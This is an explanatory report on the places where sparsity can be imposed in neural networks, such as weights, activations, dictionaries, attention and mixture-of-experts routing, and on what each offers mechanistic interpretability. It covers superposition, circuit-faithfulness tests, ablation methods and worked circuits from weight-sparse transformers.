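# Where sparsity is imposed in neural networks and what each location buys for understanding them

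## What does it mean for part of a network to be sparse?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Large language models have billions of these numbers, and nobody can tell how a model reaches an answer by reading them. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out by finding the internal parts that produce a behaviour and tracing how they combine.

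A vector or matrix is sparse when most of its entries are zero. Zeros add nothing to a sum, so a person explaining the result can leave them out. A network contains many vectors and matrices, so "a sparse network" can mean at least five things, depending on where the zeros are: in the weights, in the activations of neurons, in a dictionary that researchers learn from those activations, in the attention pattern, or in the choice among sub-networks known as experts. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how a language model works.

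### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and its individual entries channels. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

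$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The attention step moves information between tokens through several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for each token. The head then compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the values and adds the result to the token's residual stream. For example, if a model has to close a string in Python code, a head could match the query of the latest token with the key of the opening quotation mark, whose value carries the information "single" or "double". Each link between two positions is an attention edge. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so over a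 text of 256 tokens an ordinary head has 32,896 edges, most with very small weights.

The feed-forward step (the MLP in the formula) treats each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, and each entry of the inner vector $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is one neuron. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the channels, adds a constant, applies the activation function $\sigma$, and passes the result back to the residual stream through a second set of weights. The older activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. GELU and Swish, which are smoother and more common in modern language models, shrink small inputs without zeroing them (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, 2025). So in many current models a neuron's output is rarely exactly zero, even when it is very small.

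The entries of matrices such as $W_1$ are weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the values the network computes from a particular input, and they change from token to token.

Training consists mostly of predicting the next token in a great deal of text. The pretraining loss is the average penalty on those predictions, and each penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to measure capability. Any claim that a network is simple needs a measure of capability alongside it, because a network that predicts badly may be simple inside merely because it does so little.

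### Superposition

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so labelling neurons isn't enough to understand a network. The usual explanation is superposition. Researchers had speculated about it earlier, but the idea in its present form comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which showed it happening in small trained networks.

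The idea of superposition assumes that a network represents a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "inside a quoted string", as a direction in the space of activations. Features on perpendicular directions do not interfere with one another, but a two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

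Take three features that rarely occur together, say Hebrew text, chess notation and DNA sequences, and store them in two dimensions. The best arrangement is three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart:

- Hebrew: (1, 0)
- chess: (−0.5, 0.87)
- DNA: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's arrow. On Hebrew text the activations are (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, which a ReLU sets to zero, so the network recovers "Hebrew" perfectly. If a text contains both Hebrew and chess notation, the arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and after the ReLU both features come through at half strength. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel, and the activations are the same as for a text with none of them.

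How much this hurts depends on how often the features coincide. If each one turns up independently in 1 input out of 100, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. If each turns up in half of all inputs, half of all inputs have a collision. Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence in training. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. With features that were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. (This is sparsity in the data, and it is what makes superposition pay. The rest of the report is about sparsity that researchers impose on the network or on a description of it.)

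The ReLU is essential to the trick. For a purely linear network, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the arrow for feature $i$ and $I_i$ its importance. The left-hand sum is the cost of failing to represent features and the right-hand sum is the cost of interference. With three equally important features, the triangle above costs nothing on the left and six times 0.25, or 1.5, on the right. Ignoring one feature and giving the other two perpendicular arrows costs 1. So a linear network gains nothing from the triangle. With a ReLU, negative overlaps become free as long as only one feature is present at a time, and the triangle wins.

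The coordinates of this small network are confusing to inspect one at a time. The second is 0.87 on chess and −0.87 on DNA, and the first responds to all three features. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that when features share dimensions, the weights between features end up in superposition too. In the triangle, the ideal circuit would connect each feature only to itself. The actual table of feature-to-feature connections has the three useful entries of 1, but also six unwanted entries of −0.5. Olah and colleagues call these unwanted entries interference weights, and think they may be the main obstacle to understanding the connections in a whole model, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one prompt.

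This is certain only for toy networks. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and they cite a study in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Most work on sparsity still takes superposition as its starting point. Elhage and colleagues described two basic ways to deal with it, which could also be combined. One is to train networks that have less superposition, and the other is to accept it and find the directions the features lie on after training. Both approaches rely on sparsity, but they apply it to different objects.

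### Five places to put the zeros

It matters both where the zeros are and whether they change with the input. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of methods for shrinking networks, distinguishes model sparsity, where the same entries are zero on every input, from ephemeral sparsity, where the zero entries depend on the input.

Sparse weights are a form of model sparsity. Engineers have long pruned finished networks, removing unimportant weights mainly to save memory and computation. To make networks easier to interpret, Gao and colleagues instead impose sparsity during training. After each update, they keep only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the others to zero, tightening the limit until about 1 weight in 1,000 is left in their sparsest models. Both methods produce a network with a fixed set of connections. Some researchers leave the weights dense and split them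 into components, hoping that only a few components matter for any given input. The zeros are then in the description of the network and can change with the input.

When neuron activations are sparse, most neurons output zero on a given token, and a different set may be active on the next one. *ActTail* (2026) uses this to run language models faster, because the computation can skip every weight that would only multiply a zero. Sparse activations can come from the activation function, from a rule that keeps only the k largest values, or from setting small values to zero in a trained model.

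A sparse dictionary does not change the network. Researchers record a layer's activations $h$ and train a second, small model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild them as $h \approx Dz$. The columns of $D$ are a large collection of directions, and the entries of $z$, called latents, are the amounts of each direction used. Training pushes $z$ towards a low L0, the number of nonzero entries. The hidden state $h$ itself is not sparse, as Barez and colleagues note. A dictionary for 1,000 channels might have 16,000 latents, of which 50 are active on a token, while all 1,000 channels of $h$ remain nonzero.

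Sparse attention sets most of the edges in a head's attention pattern to exactly zero, so each token receives information from only a few positions. A fixed mask can do this, for example by blocking everything more than 100 tokens back. For interpretability, however, researchers usually train a model, from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing one, to select the edges for each input.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many blocks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

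| Location | What is zero | Do the zeros change with the input? | Trained in or fitted afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Most entries of the weight matrices | No (yes for components of dense weights) | Trained in, or pruned afterwards; components are fitted afterwards |
| Neuron activations | The outputs of most neurons in a layer | Yes | Usually trained in; small values can be cut off afterwards |
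| Dictionary latents | Most entries of the code $z$, while the network's own activations stay dense | Yes | Fitted afterwards |
| Attention edges | Most of the shares a head gives to other positions | Usually; a fixed mask is the exception | Trained in, from scratch or by fine-tuning |
| Experts used | The contribution of every expert the router passes over | Yes | Trained in, together with the router |

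These choices can overlap. The sparsest networks of Gao and colleagues also limit activations, so that about 1 in 4 is nonzero. Each expert in an MoE model is a complete feed-forward network with its own activation sparsity. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in every layer.

### One layer, three kinds of sparsity

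An example shows how much these meanings differ. A matrix that maps 1,000 channels to 4,000 neurons has 4 million weights.

If only 1 weight in 1,000 is kept, 4,000 remain, an average of one per neuron. If these were chosen at random, about 37% of the neurons would have no input and would be useless. Gao and colleagues reduce this risk by not zeroing a weight when that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights. A complete diagram of this matrix has 4,000 lines and is the same for every text the model processes, but the sparse weights don't limit how many neurons fire at once.

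Alternatively, all 4 million weights can stay while only 40 neurons, or 1% of the total, fire on each token. Each neuron has 1,000 incoming weights, so 40,000 weights feed the active neurons on any one token. A different 40 neurons may fire on the next token, so over a long text all 4 million weights can feed an active neuron at some point. Explaining why the other neurons stayed silent on a given token requires examining their weights too.

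If each of 128 experts has its own matrix of this size, the layer stores 512 million weights, practically all of them nonzero. The router chooses 8 experts for each token, so one token uses 32 million weights, eight times as many as in the original dense layer. The model is sparse because each token leaves 120 experts unused, but its weights are dense. Gao and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote because "sparse model" so often means an MoE model.

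### Less to explain, or the same amount elsewhere

All five share the hope that fewer active parts will leave less to explain. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which summarizes work by Gao and colleagues for a general audience, suggests that a network might be simpler to understand if it had many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. Ordinary networks connect each neuron to thousands of others. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues predicted for a related reason that MoE models would show less superposition. Neurons for German text have no use on French text, so an MoE model can skip them there. Extra neurons then add little computation, and there is less to gain from squeezing several features into one.

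A general worry is that making one part of a network sparse can move complexity to another part. If the network still does the task, the same computation must still happen somewhere. Suppose one neuron adds up eight positive signals, using eight incoming weights. Limiting every neuron to two incoming weights makes each neuron easier to describe, but it makes the circuit larger, because the same sum now takes seven neurons in three stages, with fourteen weights in total.

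Sparsity at the other locations can also leave a network hard to understand. A neuron can have several meanings even when few neurons are active. In one toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with ten very rare features and five neurons, each feature came to occupy a pair of neurons. A dictionary can give a short list of latents for every token without explaining how one set of latents is turned into the next, and Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built this way may partly reflect the researcher's chosen abstraction. An attention head with only two edges per token can still send a great deal of information along each. A router that picks 8 experts out of 128 can choose among about 1.4 trillion combinations, so complexity removed from the individual experts may reappear in the routing.

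## How can one tell a localised behaviour from complexity that has moved?

Checking a whole language model for displaced complexity is too much work, so researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour and look for the parts that produce it. A common choice is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Ann handed the bill to", a model should answer "Tom". Researchers treat the network as a graph, with units such as neurons or attention heads as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that supposedly carries out the behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by ablating nodes, which means rerunning the network with some activations replaced by zero or another value, and seeing how the output changes.

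### What a circuit has to pass

Comparing the sizes of circuits means little unless they reach the same task loss, which is the average penalty on the tokens that matter for the behaviour. A loss of 0.15 means that the right token typically gets a probability of about 86%. If one network reaches that level with 20 neurons and another needs 300, the first has the smaller circuit. The sizes must also be counted in the same units. One feed-forward block in Google's Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so a circuit of 24 such blocks is much bigger than one of 2,000 neurons.

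A circuit is sufficient if the network still does the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It is necessary if the network fails when only the circuit is ablated. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. If two attention heads can each supply the name "Tom", either is sufficient and neither is necessary. A deletion that does no harm may therefore show only that another part of the network took over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, treats such redundancy as a central problem.

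Showing that a task needs a circuit is also weak evidence that the circuit belongs to that task alone, because deleting something that every task needs will break this task too. Removing a selective circuit harms its own behaviour and leaves others largely intact. The same question of selectivity arises when researchers delete whole experts to remove a capability.

The circuit should also be stable. Most of its nodes should matter on each prompt of the task, and a new search with another random seed should find roughly the same ones. Averages can hide instability. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a well-known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They measured what percentage of the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one remains when only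 the circuit is kept. The circuit did well on average, but scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

All of these results need a control, such as a random set of nodes of the same size, or the same search on an untrained network.

### What to put in place of a missing part

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero may be an unusual value for a node. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every text. It carries no information about the prompt, but later layers have adapted to the 5, so setting it to zero can disrupt them and make the neuron look important for the task. Experiments in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) fit this account, since the circuit had to include more components to keep its performance under zero ablation.

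Mean ablation uses the node's average over a set of reference prompts, and resampling uses its value on some other prompt. Both keep activations closer to their normal range, but they remove only what varies between the prompts. If every reference prompt is an IOI sentence, the components that predict "a name comes next" keep working even when they are outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues show the effect in a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One edge carries only the positions of the characters. It looks unnecessary under resampling, because positions are the same in every prompt, but it is essential under zero ablation. Both results are correct because they concern different tasks, and only the task tested by zero ablation includes working out the positions.

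The choice has large effects. The original IOI study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the network's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, at the token positions the circuit specifies, median recovery rose well above 100%. They also found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information the network needed, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information, as when resampling brings in the name "Mary" from another prompt. To reduce spoofing, they replace a node's output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component of GPT-2 on the IOI task, this optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of the damage of resampling and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation.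 So for a typical component, most of the damage the older methods measured came from the replacement value. However, a test that keeps a small circuit and fits thousands of constants around it adds thousands of numbers to the explanation.

### Four nodes that fool the test

A subtler problem arises when a search ablates many nodes together. Suppose the contributions of four nodes, A, B, C and D, add up to a score, and the network answers "he" if the score is positive and "she" if it is negative. On one prompt, A contributes +1, B +4, C −4 and D +1.

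| Nodes kept | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2 | he |
| A, D | 2 | he |
| A, C, D | −2 | she |
| A, B, D | 6 | he |

B and C are the two strongest nodes, but they happen to cancel on this prompt, so keeping only A and D reproduces the network's score exactly. A search for small circuits will therefore wrongly treat B and C as doing nothing. On another prompt, B may be inactive while C still contributes −4, in which case the network answers "she" but the supposed circuit still gives "he". A search over thousands of nodes has many chances to find sets that cancel, and rewarding small circuits favours leaving those sets out.

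One remedy is to ablate the discarded nodes in random combinations and by random amounts. With B at a quarter of its strength and C at three quarters, the score falls to 0, which exposes the problem. Adversarial ablation searches for the most harmful combination, which here is removing B and leaving C alone. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of ablation when splitting the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 active parts. For each token, the method labels most of these parts unimportant, and the adversary may weaken only those.

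The result depends on how long the adversary searches. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the next-token probabilities as a KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal. But a perfect score may be the wrong goal, because unused parts of a network still produce a little interference. A strong enough adversary can combine this interference until the output changes, so even an accurate circuit would score badly. Bushnaq and colleagues have no full answer to this, but they suggest asking for robustness to the ablations that a researcher might realistically want to make.

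### The same circuit for every task

The largest direct test of stability and selectivity found units with one of these properties, but none with both. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five ordinary dense models, namely the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

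They divided each model into units at two scales. The coarse units, called components, are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, between 234 and 1,188 per model. The fine units are single feed-forward neurons, between 229,376 and 350,208 per model. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit by estimating how much the answer would change if the unit took its value from an altered prompt. They used two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which avoid a separate run for every unit. The top 10% of units formed the circuit for each prompt, and units in at least half of these circuits formed the circuit for the task.

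Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. Necessity is the accuracy lost by zeroing the task circuit minus the accuracy lost by zeroing a matched random set, divided by the original accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is deleted than when another task's circuit is deleted.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
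|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits recur from prompt to prompt, but deleting the circuit for addition hurts science questions about as much as deleting the circuit for science questions does. The neuron circuits are much more selective, but they contain only about 4% of the neurons that matter on a typical prompt. Mean ablation showed the same pattern.

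Part of the explanation is that the components are coarse. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit of 24 components contains on average between 20 and 24 of the model's 26 feed-forward blocks, depending on the task. Deleting it removes most of the model's feed-forward computation, so it would be surprising if only one task suffered. Li and Subramani also deleted only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For addition, the effect was selective, since addition lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. The effect was not selective for the remaining five tasks.

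The scoring method also mattered. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

Li and Subramani repeated the tests on Gemma 2 2B with the latents of sparse autoencoders. The latent circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits (226 units versus 2,242) and equally selective, with a mean consistency of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for the neuron circuits. The IOI result illustrates one possible reason for low consistency. Deleting the 256 latents that recur across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but deleting each prompt's own top latents sharply reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, and that the latents that pick the name differ from prompt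 to prompt.

The study uses small models on tasks with short answers, and it tests what happens when circuits are deleted, not whether they are sufficient on their own. It still gives good reason to doubt any claim of localisation that rests on a circuit being necessary.

### Circuits in networks that learned nothing

A search can find a working circuit even in a network that has never been trained. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reported that deleting some of a random network's weights by a simple rule gave 80% accuracy on handwritten digits and 24% on small photographs. Guessing gives 10% on either task. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, then searched for the best weights to keep. They gave a large image network 69 million random weights, never changed any of them, and learned only a mask that kept 30%. The masked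 network correctly classified 73.3% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, matching a smaller network with 21.8 million trained weights.

The learning took place in the choice of which weights to keep. Specifying a mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights takes about 61 million bits, which is plenty of room to store a solution. Specifying a circuit of 30 nodes out of 10,000 takes only about 291 bits, though that may still be enough for a task with two possible answers. A search that selects circuits by their task loss may therefore build a solution that the original network never used. Whether this happens with circuits in weight-sparse networks is still an open question.

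Other methods have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases where sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other causal methods gave plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social judgement in a dead salmon. Random networks still pass on information about which words are in the text, so their results may be well above chance, and a finding has to beat those results.

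### Where the complexity can go, and how to count it

Even a circuit that passes these tests may be simple only because something outside it has become more complicated. Besides extra nodes and the router's choices, both described earlier, there are at least four places to look:

- A dictionary may use fewer latents per token because it has many more to choose from.
- A dictionary may leave an error, the part of the activations it fails to rebuild. Li and Subramani held this error fixed while they deleted latents, and at one layer it made up 53% of the variance.
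- The strengths of the active units may carry information that a list of their names leaves out.
- The labels that people give to the parts may be vague, or may cover several unrelated uses.

Bits offer a common unit for some of these. If $k$ of $n$ things are active and every combination is equally likely, naming the combination takes

$$\log_2 \binom{n}{k} \text{ bits.}$$

For example, a router's choice of 8 experts out of 128 takes about 40 bits per token per layer. For a network with 1 million nonzero weights out of 1 billion, the formula gives 11.4 million bits, and the same list applies to every text. For a dictionary with 50 active latents out of 1 million, it gives 782 bits, but each token needs a new list. After about 14,600 tokens, the lists of latents are longer in total than the list of weights.

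Both figures are incomplete. The values of the million weights, at 16 bits each, add 16 million bits. The strengths of 50 latents, at 7 bits each, add 350 bits per token. The dictionary, with a million directions in a space of 1,000 channels, takes 8 billion bits at 8 bits per number. The list of weights also leaves out how the sparse network's activations change from token to token.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use a similar count to argue that a dictionary can be too sparse. They estimate that each token takes at most $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ bits, where $D$ is the size of the dictionary and $B$ the number of bits for each strength. (This is slightly more than the binomial formula gives, because it also encodes the order of the list.) A published dictionary for GPT-2, with 65 active latents out of 25,000, takes 1,405 bits per token and explains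 93% of the variance, while sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would be much sparser, but it would be a lookup table and explain nothing. Only one latent is ever active, so L0 is as low as it can be, yet the formula gives about 2,006 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, which results from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.)

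The same thing can happen on a small scale. Suppose two independent features are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary with one latent for each has an average L0 of 0.20 and needs 0.938 bits per token. Adding a third latent for "both at once", and using the other two only when their feature appears alone, lowers L0 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.954 bits. Measured by length, the description has become more complicated despite its lower L0. If the two features usually occurred together, the third latent would be worth having. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose using description length to decide whether to add such a latent.

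A bit count is an incomplete measure of how hard a network is to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a short list of the weights in use on a token is only a proxy for a short account of what the network computes with them. Labels for the network's parts are even harder to count. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides the length of an explanation into the length needed to describe its structure, which is objective, and the length needed to interpret its parts, which depends on the reader. A latent labelled "legal text" seems easy to interpret, but if it also fires on recipes, an accurate label is longer, and so is the whole explanation.

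## Do networks with mostly zero weights have smaller circuits?

Pruning a trained network does not seem to make its parts easier to understand. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier. After each round they retrained it and counted how many of 2,048 units in the later layers picked out a recognisable concept, such as a texture or a kind of object. The count held steady until about 83% of the weights were gone, then fell along with accuracy. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) used a different interpretability score and found a correlation of only 0.092 between that score and the share of weights pruned. Some networks scored well on interpretability even though their accuracy was only 0.1%.

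Pruning may help more with understanding a network's connections than with understanding its individual units. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that training and pruning small image networks produces groups of neurons that connect strongly to one another and weakly to the rest. The grouping is often clearer than in random networks with equally sparse weights.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made only the last layer sparse. In ResNet-50, this layer scores each class of image with a weighted sum of 2,048 features. They fitted new weights $\beta$ with a penalty proportional to

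$$\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1 ,$$

whose second term pushes many weights to exactly zero. Each class then used 20 to 30 features, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%. The ten features with the largest weights for each class gave the sparse layer 69.8% accuracy on their own, and without them it managed 10.8%. The dense layer scored 58.5% with only its top ten and 55.2% without them, so a list of its top features says much less about its decisions.

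Wong and colleagues also showed people five features of an unnamed class and asked which of three images the model would score highest. People chose correctly 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. But the features came from a dense network, and whatever made them hard to explain remained in the earlier layers.

### Training on a budget of nonzero weights

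Gao and colleagues limited the number of nonzero weights throughout the network during training, zeroing all but the largest weights in each matrix after every update. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. A zeroed weight still receives a gradient, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it one of the largest in its matrix. The network starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed usually falls steadily over the first half of training.

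The limit also covers the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. It does not cover a dense table that adjusts the output scores based only on the latest token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, this table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the 0.9 million nonzero weights of the smallest budget. Because of the table, the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow which. Its entries are easy to interpret, but the design still deliberately moves complexity out of the sparse part.

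The training text is Python code written by two OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and 25 billion are closer to ordinary code. A typical network has 8 layers and 2,048 channels.

### Finding the smallest circuit

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a Python snippet. In one task, it chooses between a single and a double quote to close a string. In another, it chooses between `.add` and `+=`, depending on whether a variable created earlier is a set or a string.

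The nodes are very small. A node is one neuron, one entry of a query, key or value vector, or one residual channel at the point where a block reads it or writes to it. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning method gives every node a number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1. If $\tau_i$ is positive the node stays, and otherwise its average activation replaces it. Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only these numbers, to minimise

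$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\,(\text{number of nodes kept}).$$

The switch from "out" to "in" is a sudden step with no useful slope, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead to decide which way to move $\tau_i$. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is exactly 0.15. An automatic tuner repeats the whole search 256 times for each model and task, with different settings. The method also rescales and shifts the pruned network's output scores, though Gao and colleagues are not sure this step is justified in general.

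Two choices make the test stricter. Each removed node's value is replaced with its average over all the training text rather than the task's prompts, so a node that signals "a string is open" on every prompt has to be in the circuit. The same mask also applies to all prompts and token positions, so the circuit can't change from prompt to prompt.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The ratio was roughly the same at every task loss tested.

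Part of this gap comes from counting edges. If 30 channels feed 30 neurons, a dense network has 900 edges between them, even if most hardly matter. With only 1 weight in 1,000 left, the same 60 nodes might share one or two. Counting nodes removes this advantage. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes in networks trained on simple stories. Sparse networks had smaller circuits for matching "he" or "she" to a name and for a simplified IOI task. For predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse networks beat the dense one, and by less. So the basic finding holds up, but the factor of 16 belongs to one unit of measurement and one set of tasks. (Drori's main argument is that these circuits can misrepresent what the network computes, however small they are.)

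Sparser weights also reduce capability. Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights from 14.8 million down to 0.9 million. In a network of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but a worse pretraining loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and a better loss.

A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights has more places to put them. Listing 1 million positions takes about 8.1 million bits when there are 100 million to choose from and, as calculated earlier, 11.4 million bits when there are 1 billion. The extra 3.3 million bits can store information in the pattern of connections. The whole network therefore takes more bits to describe, even though the circuit for each task gets smaller.

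Some complexity may also move into the strengths of activations. Gao and colleagues replaced each node in a circuit with a switch with only two output values and measured how much performance on the task fell. The results were noisy, but networks with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance, the opposite of the trend for circuit size. A circuit with few edges may therefore need a longer explanation of what each level of activation means.

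The circuits were also necessary, since ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task. This result does not show whether the circuits are selective.

### Closing a string

The simplest explained circuit selects the quote mark that closes a string. The prompt contains either `("` or `('`, and the network has to predict the matching `")` or `')`.

In the first feed-forward block, two neurons read the two residual channels that distinguish the opening quotes and write to two more channels. Channel 985 becomes positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. Channel 460 becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it encodes the quote type.

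In layer 10, one attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. Its query is roughly the same positive number at every token, so the head attends to the token where the key is high, which is the opening quote. Suppose the opening quote gets a score of 8 and each of 19 other tokens gets 0. Softmax then gives the quote a share of $e^8/(e^8+19)$, or 99.4%, of the attention. The head copies the quote type almost unchanged into channel 83 at the last token, and the output layer uses it to predict the matching closing quote.

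The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses five channels, two neurons, one query, one key and one value. Channels 985 and 460 each count as two nodes, one where the feed-forward block writes to them and one where the attention head reads them.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have a total of 41 edges, 9 of which belong to this circuit. The other 32 connect these parts to the rest of the network, and some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training text. But 41 edges are few enough to check by hand, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following edges, without starting from the task's prompts.

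### Counting brackets

A harder task is to close a list of numbers with `]` if it is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. The embedding of the opening bracket writes to three channels, which a value channel of an attention head in layer 2 sums into a bracket detector. The head's query is close to zero, so the head spreads its attention evenly and averages the detector over all the tokens so far. It writes this average to channel 1249 as a measure of nesting depth.

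A head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query and has an attention sink, a fixed extra score in the softmax that lets a head attend to nothing. The sink takes nearly all the attention when the depth is low, but when the depth is high, the head attends to real tokens and raises the score of `]]`.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it depends on the length of the text. For example, a flat list of ten tokens with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, and a nested list of the same length with two has an average of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens but still has two opening brackets, its average drops to 0.1 and it is classified as flat. If the circuit describes the network accurately, the network should therefore fail on long nested lists.

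Gao and colleagues tested this on the unpruned network with lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists got longer, the activation of channel 1249 fell, and the network began to output `]` where `]]` was correct. They could also make it output `]]` for a flat list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment above the list. These predictions are better evidence than a low task loss because the search for the circuit never used such prompts. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, so they may compute the same kind of average, although other mechanisms could fail there too.

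The explanation is less complete than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, about 47 each, compared with about 10 for each part of the string circuit. The explanation also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues removed these by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. They argue that the missing parts are mostly redundant. For example, replacing one of them with a simple function of an earlier activation raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007, while zeroing it raised the loss by 0.004. But they warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

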